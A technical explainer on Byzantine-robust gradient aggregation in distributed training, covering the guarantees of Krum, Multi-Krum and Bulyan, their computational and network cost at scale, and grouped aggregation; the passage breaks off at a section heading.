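# The cost of comparing every pair of workers in robust distributed training, and what grouped and per-layer aggregation give up to reduce it

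## How Krum chooses an update and what it guarantees

Robust distributed training trains a machine learning model on many machines at once so that a minority of faulty or hostile machines cannot spoil the result. Each machine, called a worker, uses its own data to compute how the model's parameters should change to lower the model's error, and sends that change, called an update, to a server. The server combines all the workers' updates into one using an aggregation rule, changes the model accordingly and sends out the new parameters for another round. Federated learning exchanges updates in much the same way, but its workers are separate parties, such as phones or hospitals, that do not share their data. For a model with d parameters, an update is a vector of d numbers. A small image classifier may have about 80,000 parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions.

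A worker can go wrong because its process stalls, its data is badly skewed, or an attacker controls its machine. Researchers cover all these cases with the pessimistic assumption that a faulty worker, called Byzantine, may send any vector. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. Byzantine workers may collude, and the usual analysis assumes they have access to the aggregation rule and the honest updates before they send their own. The server is trustworthy and is given f, the maximum number of Byzantine workers among the n, but not their identities.

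*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed an aggregation rule for this setting called Krum. Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates, so the server's work grows with the square of the number of workers. Any substitute that needs less computation has to be judged against Krum's guarantees, which are weaker in some respects and stronger in others than short descriptions usually suggest.

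### Why the server cannot simply average

The common aggregation rule in distributed training is the plain average. Blanchard and colleagues prove that it gives a single Byzantine worker full control of the outcome. Suppose the server forms a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the updates, with fixed non-zero weights, and the last worker wants the result to equal some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

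and the sum comes out as U.

In a small example, each update is a single number. Five honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, whose mean is 1.12. Two Byzantine workers both send 5, which raises the average of all seven numbers to 2.23, about twice the honest mean. If one of the two instead sent a more extreme value, −80.6, the average would be exactly −10.

An alternative rule, returning the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two. If one of them sends 100 in the example, it pulls the mean away from the honest updates, and the other can send 17.6, which is then the mean of all seven numbers. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances than the mean, so the rule selects 17.6, although every honest worker sent a number below 2.

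Blanchard and colleagues also consider a majority approach, in which the server looks at every subset of n−f updates and keeps the one with the smallest diameter. Remote updates no longer help the attackers, but the number of subsets grows very quickly. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰. Krum combines this restriction to a majority with the distances used in the earlier approach.

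### The rule step by step

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n−f−2 other updates that lie nearest.
3. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the score of the update.
4. It returns the update with the lowest score. If several updates tie, the worker with the smallest identifier wins.

Krum requires n ≥ 2f+3. A Byzantine update has at most f−1 other Byzantine updates among its n−f−2 neighbours, so at least n−2f−1 of them are honest, which is at least two under this condition. If the Byzantine updates cluster far from the honest ones, each of their scores therefore includes some large distances. An honest update has n−f−1 other honest updates, one more than it needs, so its score can be computed without including the distance to any remote Byzantine update.

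In the example n is 7 and f is 2, the smallest n that the condition allows, and each score covers three neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 (each of the two) | 5, 1.5, 1.2 | 26.69 |

Krum returns 1.0, which is 0.12 away from the honest mean.

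Krum does not identify the Byzantine workers, and it can return one of their updates. If the two attackers both send 1.45 instead of 5, each of them scores 0.065 (zero for the other attacker, 0.0025 for the distance to 1.5 and 0.0625 for the distance to 1.2). This is lower than the best honest update's score of 0.09, so Krum returns 1.45. But the attackers had to send a value within the honest range to be chosen, and the resulting error is 0.33, whereas the two fives shifted the plain average by 1.11. The guarantees make precise the observation that Krum can choose a Byzantine update only if it is about as close to the honest updates as they are to one another.

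### Multi-Krum and Bulyan

An average of honest updates is less noisy than any single one, so Krum loses most of the benefit of having many workers by keeping only one update. Multi-Krum retains more of that benefit by averaging the m updates with the lowest Krum scores. In the example, m = 3 gives the average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which is 1.1, and m = 5 gives the honest mean, 1.12.

Multi-Krum can refer to two procedures. Blanchard and colleagues defined it as running Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, and averaging the m winners. They mention a simpler alternative that takes the m best-scoring updates from a single run, which avoids multiplying the computation by m. Today, Multi-Krum usually means the simpler procedure.

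Bulyan adds a second stage to Krum. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced it in 2018 after finding weaknesses in rules that rely on distance alone, since an update can be close to the others overall but far off in a few coordinates. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the server first applies Krum repeatedly until it has selected n−2f−2 updates. The server then takes the median of the selected updates coordinate by coordinate, and averages the n−4f−2 of them that are closest to this median. Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum because the second stage requires n ≥ 4f+3. With 15 workers, it tolerates three, compared with six for Krum.

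### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues judge a rule by what it does on average over the randomness of the honest workers' data. Let the honest updates be independent draws from one distribution G with mean g, where g is the true gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises most steeply. (The server moves the parameters the opposite way.) Let the f Byzantine updates be any vectors at all, possibly dependent on the honest ones. For an angle α with 0 ≤ α < π/2, the rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, whichever f workers are Byzantine, its output satisfies two conditions:

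- ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0, and
- for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products E‖G‖^r₁ · E‖G‖^r₂ · … whose exponents add up to r.

The inner-product inequality means that the output points, on average, to the same side as the true gradient, so a step lowers the error. The condition on the moments limits how much the output varies and lets the standard convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent apply.

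Nobody can check this definition directly in a running system, as Guerraoui and colleagues point out, because it refers to whatever the Byzantine workers might send. What one can check is a condition on the honest updates alone that is sufficient for it. For Krum the condition reads

2 · ( n − f + [ f(n−f−2) + f²(n−f−1) ] / (n−2f−2) ) · E‖G − E[G]‖² < ‖E[G]‖²

The expectation on the left is the variance of an honest update, summed over all d coordinates, and the right side is the squared length of the true gradient. η² denotes the factor in front of the variance. Bulyan, which is built on Krum, has the same condition with the same factor.

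The factor depends heavily on the size of the system. With one worker in five Byzantine it takes these values:

| n | f | η² | Required ratio of gradient length to standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 100 | 20 | about 1,300 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 200 | about 109,000 | 330 |

At a fixed Byzantine share, η² grows roughly with the square of n. If f stays fixed while n grows, η² grows only in proportion to n. It also rises sharply as f approaches its limit. With 15 workers, η² is about 61 for f = 3 and 678 for f = 6. An honest worker can divide its variance by b by using a batch b times as large. But if the system grows from 10 workers to 1,000 at a fixed Byzantine share, every honest worker would need batches about 3,000 times as large to keep satisfying the condition, which largely removes the reason for adding workers.

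The growth comes from two valid steps in the proof, each of which introduces a factor that grows with n. First, because Krum could select any update, Blanchard and colleagues bound the error for each possible choice and add the bounds, which brings in a factor of f for the Byzantine candidates. Second, when the selected update is Byzantine, the bound requires the distance from an honest update to some far-off honest one. They replace this distance with the sum of the distances from the first update to all n−f−1 other honest updates.

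The condition cannot hold throughout training, even with a small factor, because the true gradient shrinks to zero near a minimum of the error while the noise in the updates generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing that the parameters reach a basin where the gradient is no longer than η standard deviations. A larger η makes this basin larger. The server makes progress until the parameters enter the basin, where attackers can disguise their updates as noise.

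Guerraoui and colleagues found a stronger form of the same problem when workers add random noise to their updates to protect the privacy of their data. They proved that no aggregation rule can then satisfy a condition of this type, because the added noise remains when the gradient vanishes. They relaxed the condition to apply only where the gradient is longer than some threshold. In their experiments, with 15 workers and a network of 79,510 parameters, training reached reasonable accuracy in some settings where even the relaxed condition failed. They call the original condition quite stringent and stress that it is sufficient but not necessary for (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Failure of the condition is therefore not evidence that Krum has failed. In a note at the start of their paper, they also call (α, f)-resilience itself a restrictive model.

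### (f, κ)-robustness

The definition that has largely replaced it makes no assumption about randomness. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust, for f < n/2, if for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and for every subset S of n−f of them

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The squared error of the rule, measured against the mean of the honest updates, must not exceed κ times the spread of the honest updates. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better.

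The inequality has to hold for every subset because the server does not know which workers are honest. In the example, S may be the five low numbers, but it may also be 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 5 and 5, in which case the workers that sent 0.8 and 1.0 were the Byzantine ones. This second set has a mean of 2.76 and a spread of 3.36. An output of 1.1 then has a squared error of 2.76, which is 0.82 times the spread. The output is far from the honest mean, but the definition allows this because the server has little information to work with when honest workers disagree so much.

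Allouah and colleagues prove the property for a slight variant of Krum, in which each neighbourhood has n−f members, counting the update itself. That is one neighbour more than in the original. (In the example the variant returns 1.1 and not 1.0.) Their coefficient is

κ = 6 (1 + f/(n−2f)) = 6 (n−f)/(n−2f)

and the proof is short enough to follow. Fix any S. The winner's score is no larger than the average score of the members of S. Each of these scores is in turn no larger than the sum of squared distances from that member to all of S, since the neighbourhood holds the n−f nearest updates and S is merely some set of the same size. Working out the average gives twice the sum of squared deviations in S. So the winner lies close to its own neighbours. The neighbourhood and S both have n−f members out of n, so they share at least n−2f updates, and each shared update is a bridge: the squared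 distance from the winner to x̄_S is at most twice the squared distance from the winner to the bridge plus twice that from the bridge to x̄_S. Adding these inequalities over the bridges gives the coefficient.

The same argument works for the original rule. Its neighbourhood has one fewer member, so the overlap shrinks to n−2f−1 and the coefficient becomes 6(n−f)/(n−2f−1), which is practically the same in a large system.

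The variant's κ depends only on the share of workers that are Byzantine. If one in five is Byzantine, κ is 8, whether there are 10 workers or 1,000. It rises to 18 at two in five and grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

This also shows that the factor of 109,000, and its steep growth with n, come from the 2017 proof rather than from Krum itself. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that (f, κ)-robustness implies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. The condition on direction follows in two steps. If the honest updates are independent draws with mean g, their average also has mean g. The squared distance between Krum's expected output and g is therefore at most the expected squared distance between the output and the honest average, which is at most κ times the variance. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the output points the right way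 on average as soon as the squared gradient exceeds 8 times the variance, whatever the number of workers.

For training, κ sets the floor below which the error need not fall. Allouah and colleagues consider gradient descent in which every honest worker computes the exact gradient on its own data. Let G² bound how far these gradients spread around their mean because the workers hold different data, let L be the smoothness constant of the error function, and let Δ be the gap between the starting error and the lowest possible one. After T rounds with step size 1/L, the model returned has a squared gradient of at most

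4κG² + 4LΔ/T

Only the second term vanishes with time. If all honest workers hold the same data, G is zero and training can come arbitrarily close to a stationary point. If their data differ, the error can remain large even when κ is bounded. In an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave 17 workers very different mixtures of digits and made four of them Byzantine. Averaging without any attackers reached 98% accuracy. Krum reached 87% under one attack, 51% under another, and about 10%, no better than guessing, under the two worst. These results are consistent with the theorem, because κ is 8.7 here and the bound allows a large error when honest workers' data differ this much.

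No rule can have a κ below f/(n−2f). Suppose n−f updates equal 0 and f updates equal 1. If the zeros are the honest updates, their spread is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. But if the ones are honest and f of the zeros are Byzantine, an output of 0 misses the honest mean by f/(n−f). If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, this limit is 1/3, far below Krum's 8.

### The bounds of 2026

Part of that distance came from loose analysis and part is real. An (f, κ)-robust rule is also robust for every larger κ, so the definition alone does not give each rule a single κ. In February 2026 Bareilles and colleagues defined κ\* as the smallest κ for which a rule is robust, which is the largest ratio of squared error to spread over all inputs and all subsets S. They then bounded κ\* above and below, again for neighbourhoods of n−f members.

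For Krum, they lower the constant slightly, from 6 to (√2+1)², about 5.83, by using a better-weighted version of the inequality at the bridges. Their lower bound is more informative. Krum returns one of the updates it receives, and if the honest workers split into two equal camps, any single update misses the mean by half the distance between the camps. For even n, this construction gives κ\* ≥ (n−2)/(n−2f+2), which stays close to 1 even when a large system has only one Byzantine worker. The universal limit f/(n−2f) goes to zero in that case, so no rule that returns a single received update can reach it.

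Multi-Krum can do better. For the procedure that averages the m lowest-scoring updates at once, Bareilles and colleagues prove that κ\* is at most

(n−f)/(n−2f) · min{ (√2+1)², ( √((n−2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m )² }

As long as m is small, the bound is the same as Krum's. When Byzantine workers are very rare it starts to fall once m passes about 17% of n; with 10 Byzantine workers in 100, the formula puts the turning point at m = 39. It is lowest at m = n−f, the largest value allowed. For 100 workers the bounds come to:

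| Byzantine workers | No rule can go below | Krum, upper bound of Allouah and colleagues | Krum, bounds of Bareilles and colleagues | Multi-Krum with m = n−f, upper bound of Bareilles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 6.75 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 8 | 1.58 to 7.77 | 4.43 |
| 40 | 2 | 18 | 4.45 to 17.5 | 17.3 |

The paper presents this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but Blanchard and colleagues had already sketched a proof of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience for their repeated version, valid for large enough n. They left the question open for the version that takes the m best scores at once, which the new result covers. Practitioners had been using that version, mostly because it did better than Krum in experiments.

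The table also shows that Multi-Krum's advantage shrinks as the number of Byzantine workers grows. Its bound is well under half of Krum's with 10 Byzantine workers in 100, but almost the same with 40. The exact coefficient is not known. For n > 3f, Bareilles and colleagues show that Multi-Krum with m = n−f cannot have a κ\* below 4f/(n−2f). Their example has f updates at −1, f updates just below 1 and the rest at 0. The server discards the updates at −1 because their scores are slightly higher than the others. If those updates were honest and the ones near 1 were Byzantine, the server's average is positive while the honest average is negative. With 20 Byzantine workers in 100, the true value is therefore between 1.33 and 4.43.

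## How the cost grows with workers and parameters

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum runs in O(n²(d + log n)) time for n workers and d parameters. This notation describes how the running time grows, and leaves out constant factors, hardware speed and data transfer time. A rule with this growth rate may take a millisecond or months, depending on n and d.

### Counting the operations

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n workers, which comes to 21 for the seven workers of the earlier example, 4,950 for 100 workers and about 500,000 for 1,000. For each pair, the server subtracts one update from the other, squares the d coordinate differences and adds them up, which takes about 3d operations. All pairs together take about 1.5n²d operations. This total doubles when the number of parameters doubles and roughly quadruples when the number of workers doubles.

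The server selects neighbours using only the distances, which are single numbers. For each update, it sorts n−1 distances in about n log n steps and adds up the n−f−2 smallest, so computing all the scores takes about n² log n steps. Finding the lowest score takes another n steps. The logarithm hardly matters in practice, because even with a million workers log₂ n is only about 20, far below the number of parameters.

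Part of Krum's appeal was that its cost is only proportional to d. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) contrasts Krum with methods based on principal component analysis, whose cost grows at least with the square of d, making them useless for a model with a billion parameters. The paper also describes the cost of its own Krum-based rule as O(d), like that of averaging, but this is true only for a fixed number of workers. Averaging takes about nd additions, and computing the distances takes about 1.5n times as many operations, which is 30 times as many with 20 workers and 15,000 times as many with 10,000.

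### Repeating Krum with one set of distances

If Bulyan or the original Multi-Krum runs Krum from scratch each time, m runs take up to m times as many operations as one. With 1,000 workers, 200 of them Byzantine, Bulyan needs 598 runs. Because the number of updates shrinks with each run, together they take about 310 times as many operations as a single run on all the updates.

But removing a winner does not change the distances between the other updates, so the server can compute the n × n distance matrix once and cross out the winner's row and column after each run. With f fixed, the number of neighbours that count towards each score falls by one each time an update is removed. The server therefore subtracts one distance from each score, either the distance to the winner if it was one of the neighbours or the distance to the farthest neighbour if it was not. If the server has kept a sorted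 list of each update's distances, this takes on the order of n steps per run, regardless of model size.

*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), a framework that adds robust aggregation to the machine learning library TensorFlow, implements Bulyan in this way. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also compute the distances only once. *BYZSHIELD* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) gives the same order of cost, O(n²(d + log n)), for Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, but for Bulyan this is correct only if the server reuses the distances.

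### The matrix form and its rounding errors

Fast implementations do not subtract the updates pair by pair. They use the identity

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩

If the server stacks the updates as rows of an n × d matrix X, the product XXᵀ contains every inner product, with the squared norms on its diagonal. Each inner product takes about 2d operations, and because XXᵀ is symmetric, the server needs to compute only about half the entries, so the total is about n²d operations.

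This is a third less than the direct method, but the larger gain is in memory traffic. The direct method reads two whole updates for every pair. For 1,000 workers and a billion parameters, at 4 bytes a number, it reads 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which takes 22 minutes at 3 terabytes a second. Matrix multiplication loads a block of numbers once and uses it for many pairs, and GPUs have special circuits for this operation. Computing the same distances this way can take about a second.

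The formula can introduce rounding errors, because it may subtract large, nearly equal numbers to obtain a small one. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, the condition in the 2017 proof requires a gradient about 36 standard deviations long. If the variance is 1, an honest update has a squared norm of about 1,300, while the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the only representable numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are multiples of 8. A server that stores the inner products in this format may compute a squared distance of 8, 0 or −8 where the true value is 2, which makes the ranking of the scores meaningless. The error is worst when the honest updates agree closely, as the 2017 condition requires.

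One simple remedy is for the server to multiply 16-bit numbers but add and store the products in 32 bits, which most matrix hardware supports. A number near 1,300 then has a rounding error below 0.0001, although very long sums can accumulate more error unless the server adds them in blocks. Another is to subtract the same vector from every update beforehand, which leaves all distances unchanged and makes the norms smaller. The previous round's output is a reasonable choice for that vector, but the plain average is unsuitable because a single Byzantine worker can move it anywhere.

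Byzantine workers can also send updates with infinite or undefined coordinates, and Damaskinos and colleagues call support for these crucial when workers are actually malicious. One such coordinate makes every distance to that update infinite or undefined. The server has to rank the update last explicitly, because comparisons with an undefined value do not give a usable order.

### Arithmetic, storage and traffic

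The following times are calculated rather than measured, assuming a model with a billion parameters, n²d operations to compute the distances, 4 bytes per number and a single 100-gigabit-per-second link into the server. One data-centre GPU reaches roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit matrix multiplication, while 10¹² is more typical of a server without GPUs.

| Workers | Distances at 10¹⁵ operations/s | Distances at 10¹² operations/s | Storage for the updates | Time to receive them |
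|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 17 minutes | 4 TB | 320 seconds |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 40 TB | 53 minutes |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 116 days | 400 TB | 8.9 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 32 years | 4 PB | 3.7 days |

On the faster server, receiving the updates takes longer than comparing them until the number of workers is very large. Reception takes 32nd/B seconds on a link of B bits per second, and the distances take n²d/R seconds at R operations per second. The two are equal at

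n = 32R/B

Comparison and reception times both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so that number does not affect how many workers it takes for comparison to become the slower step. With the figures above, this crossover comes at about 320,000 workers on the faster server, where comparison and reception each take about 28 hours, and at about 320 workers on the slower one. A slower link raises the crossover, and compressing the updates lowers it. If workers compress their updates 146-fold and the server expands them before comparing, the crossover on the faster server falls to about 2,200 workers.

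A server that averages also has to receive n updates, so Krum doesn't account for all of the traffic. But averaging can reduce traffic and memory in ways that Krum can't, because Krum needs the updates separately. With averaging, machines along the way can add updates together before passing them on, so that no link has to carry all of them. The server can also keep one running sum of 4 GB and discard each update after adding it.

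The server can reduce the storage without changing the result. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the workers can send their updates in slices, all in the same order, and the server can add each slice's contribution to the distances and then discard the slice. Afterwards, the selected worker has to send its update again, or all m selected workers do in Multi-Krum. The server also has to keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each worker's original update so that it can detect a Byzantine worker that sends a different vector the second time. The distance matrix stays in memory and takes 4 MB for 1,000 workers and 4 TB for a million, or half that if the server stores each pair only once.

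Several machines can share the work in the same way. Each of p machines receives, holds and compares a different 1/p of the coordinates, and the machines then add up their partial distances. The same addition works across the layers of a model. The result is identical to flat Krum's. For 100,000 workers, a hundred GPUs, each with its own link, would cut the comparison time from 2.8 hours to under two minutes and the reception time from 8.9 hours to about five minutes, plus the time to exchange the partial distances. Because comparison and reception speed up by the same factor, the number of workers at which they take equal time does not change.

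### Comparison with the cost of training

If the server spends ten seconds computing distances, the delay is a problem when the workers compute for one second but hardly noticeable when they compute for twenty minutes. A common rule of thumb for language models is that computing a gradient takes 6d operations per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2d operations, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4d.

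If each worker processes T tokens per round, its training takes 6dT operations and the training of all workers together takes 6ndT. The distances take n²d. The ratio between the distances and the total training work is therefore

n / (6T)

and d cancels again. A larger model makes the distances more expensive, but makes training more expensive by the same factor. The number of workers and the amount of data each one processes decide which of the two dominates. The size of the model matters through memory and traffic.

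The ratio varies greatly between kinds of training. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on machines that independent participants contributed over the internet. Each participant trained on 11.8 million tokens between exchanges, in 30 steps of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens. By the rule of thumb, this takes about 71 million × d operations per worker. Comparing 24 updates, about the average number submitted per round, takes 576 × d. The computing phase lasted 20 minutes, so a server as fast as one participant's machine would need about 10 milliseconds to compute the distances. With about 8,400 participants, the comparison would take as long as the training.

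Phones process much less data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports rounds of 6,500 devices for Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. If each phone trains on 1,000 tokens (an assumed figure), all the phones together perform 39 million × d operations, and computing the pairwise distances takes another 42 million × d. Krum would roughly double the system's total arithmetic, and the server would do all the added work. This need not delay training, because a GPU server is far faster than a phone, but the server would need substantial computing power, whereas averaging needs almost none.

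### Measured overheads

Damaskinos and colleagues measured the overhead with 19 workers and one server. Each machine had two Intel Xeon E5-2630 processors, 128 GiB of memory and a 10 gigabit Ethernet connection. They trained a convolutional network with 1.75 million parameters to classify small colour images. The server allowed for four Byzantine workers, but none attacked. Ordinary TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. Plain averaging in their framework took 7% longer than ordinary TensorFlow, so Multi-Krum's aggregation rule accounts for only part of the 19%.

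Aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. These shares do not quite match the slowdowns. A round that spends 52% of its time on aggregation is more than twice as long as it would be if aggregation took no time, so the 43% slowdown must also reflect the time that averaging takes in ordinary TensorFlow, or a difference in the number of rounds.

The operation count accounts for little of the overhead. With 19 workers and 1.75 million parameters, n²d is about 630 million operations, which take less than a millisecond at 10¹² operations per second. The server received 133 MB of updates per round, which takes at least a tenth of a second over its link, so if aggregation took 27% of the time, it must have lasted at least 40 milliseconds. Memory access, copying, sorting and the final averaging probably took most of that. The calculated distance times are therefore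 lower limits, and a real implementation can be many times slower, particularly at small scale.

The measurements also show that a rule whose cost grows linearly with n can be slower than one whose cost grows quadratically. The coordinate-wise median, which has linear cost, took 35% of the running time, more than Multi-Krum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found the same on a GPU, an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, using random updates from 7 to 39 workers. Multi-Krum's time appeared to grow with the square of n, as expected, but it was shorter than that of the median in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, for up to 7 workers with 100,000 parameters, 15 workers with a million and 17 workers with ten million. GPUs compute many distances in parallel efficiently, whereas a median requires sorting or selection at every coordinate. The GPU's limited fast memory restricted tests of their Bulyan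 variant to fewer than 24 workers.

In the tests by Damaskinos and colleagues, all the TensorFlow-based systems processed updates at the same rate with up to six workers. With more workers, the robust rules fell behind, Bulyan most of all. The gap was smaller for ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, and they conclude that the relative overhead of robustness falls as models become larger or more complex. Size alone cannot explain this, because the distance computation also grows with d. The relative overhead falls when training takes more computation per parameter. Convolutional networks apply the same parameters at many positions in an image, so computing their gradients can take far more work than the number of parameters suggests. A language model ten times as large, trained on the same number of tokens per round, would have the same relative overhead.

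Raising f to allow for more Byzantine workers made aggregation faster in these tests, because the server counts fewer neighbours and Bulyan needs fewer runs. However, a higher f weakens the guarantees.

### How many workers real systems have

Large training runs over the internet have few workers. In the run of Lidin and colleagues, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the server side accepted at most 20 of them, with an average of 16.9. At least 70 different participants took part over the whole run. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run of a 10-billion-parameter model, peaked at about 14 participating machines.

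*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) opened the training of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, to consumer GPUs. The run attracted more contributors, with 330 machines joining and leaving throughout its 40 days.

Fleets of phones are several orders of magnitude larger, but each round uses only a small sample. When Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard with its older system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point during the 38 days. Each of the 3,000 rounds used 6,500 devices, and 8.5 million devices contributed in total. Daly and colleagues do not give this model's size, but the largest model their new system has trained so far has 10 million parameters.

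The next table uses the earlier assumptions to estimate how much computation Krum would need in each of these systems. Only the system that Damaskinos and colleagues tested actually uses Krum. The estimate for Pluralis-8B is too high because it is based on all 330 contributors being present at once and sending whole updates.

| System | Workers | Parameters | Distances at 10¹⁵ operations/s | Distances at 10¹² operations/s | Storage | Time to receive |
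|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggregaThor test | 19 | 1.75 million | under 1 microsecond | 0.6 milliseconds | 133 MB | 0.01 seconds |
| Covenant-72B, one round | 24 | 72 billion | 0.04 seconds | 41 seconds | 6.9 TB | 9 minutes |
| Pluralis-8B, all contributors | 330 | 8.6 billion | 0.9 seconds | 16 minutes | 11 TB | 15 minutes |
| Gboard, one round | 6,500 | 10 million (assumed) | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes | 260 GB | 21 seconds |
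| Gboard, every available device | 35.5 million | 10 million (assumed) | 146 days | 400 years | 1.4 PB | 32 hours |

For Covenant-72B, computing the distances takes trivial compute, but the network traffic is a serious problem. Lidin and colleagues had to reduce it whatever aggregation rule they used. Participants send only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which makes an update more than 146 times smaller. All the updates in a round then total about 47 GB, which would take 4 seconds to send over the assumed link. The whole exchange took 70 seconds on average.

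Their existing protection against bad updates takes more computation than Krum's distances would. A validator tests a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one lowers the model's error on a little data. One forward pass on a 2,048-token sequence takes about 4,096 × d operations, seven times the 576 × d for comparing all 24 updates.

In Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven consecutive stages. Each worker holds one stage and averages its parameters only with other workers on the same stage, so no worker has a whole update to send. If the 330 contributors were spread evenly, comparing every pair within a stage would involve about 47 workers and a seventh of the parameters. Doing this for all seven stages would take about a fiftieth of the time in the table.

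The same caution applies to data centres, which can have far more processors than workers in Krum's sense. Meta trained Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs. If every GPU computed a whole update, calculating the distances would take 30 hours on one processor running at 10¹⁵ operations per second. But many GPUs share each copy of the model. With 128 GPUs per copy, for example, there are 128 updates to compare, which would take the same processor about 7 seconds, and the cluster could divide that work among thousands of processors.

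A round of Gboard training lasted 18 minutes on average, so spending 0.4 seconds on the distances would be negligible, but the 7 minutes on the slower server would be a substantial delay. The slower time may be more relevant to Google's new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data and trusted server hardware, which outsiders can check, computes the updates. Daly and colleagues used as few as 14 machines and expect that much larger models may need GPUs. A Byzantine phone can still supply bad data under this system but can no longer send an arbitrary vector.

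### Where the cost is prohibitive

Quadratic growth in the number of workers is not a serious weakness of robust aggregation at the scale of Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's experiments, although they list it as one. They used 15 and 25 workers, and comparing 25 updates takes 625 × d operations, about as many as training a d-parameter language model on 104 tokens. With a few dozen or a few hundred workers, Krum is computationally feasible for models of any size now in use, provided that the server has a GPU and can receive the updates.

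How far this extends depends on the time available. In t seconds a server can compare √(Rt/d) updates. In one minute, this gives:

| Parameters | Workers at 10¹⁵ operations/s | Workers at 10¹² operations/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 77,000 | 2,400 |
| 1 billion | 7,700 | 240 |
| 72 billion | 910 | 29 |

Using a hundred times the hardware raises these numbers only tenfold. Comparing every pair is too much work for one server when there are hundreds of thousands of workers with a billion parameters each, or tens of millions of phones in a single round. Even a thousand GPUs would take about three and a half hours per round for the phones. A server without GPUs reaches its limit much sooner, at a few hundred workers with a billion parameters each. Any method that requires far more computation per operation, as encryption does, also reaches its limit much sooner.

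## Aggregating in groups and the work it saves

With 10,000 workers, flat Krum compares about 50 million pairs of updates. If the server divides the workers into 400 groups of 25 and compares updates only inside each group, it needs 120,000 comparisons. Comparing the 400 group results with each other adds 79,800. Grouped aggregation skips most pairs, so its result generally differs from flat Krum's.

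### Choosing a rule for each level

Rajput, Wang and colleagues, in *DETOX*, a system that also makes workers duplicate each other's computations, describe a general procedure that accepts any two aggregation rules:

1. The server randomly divides the n updates into n/s groups of s.
2. It applies the inner rule to each group, which gives one vector per group.
3. It applies the outer rule to these n/s vectors and returns the result.

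Grouped aggregation is called the median of means when the server averages within each group and then takes a median of those averages. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all its inputs. The geometric median stays near the majority of the inputs however far away the others are. But a single Byzantine worker can move its group's average anywhere, so the server needs more than 2f groups to tolerate f Byzantine workers. The paper requires at least 2(1+ε)f groups, for some fixed ε above zero. With 1,000 workers, eight of them Byzantine, 20 groups of 50 meet this requirement for ε = 0.25. For a given f, the server's work grows only linearly with the number of workers.

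The opposite arrangement applies Krum inside each group and averages the vectors it selects. This protects every group that has few enough Byzantine workers, but an attacker who controls one group's result also controls the average. Using Krum at both levels avoids this weakness by comparing the groups' results too. The server can also keep grouping and aggregating the results until only one vector is left, forming a tree.

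### The best group size

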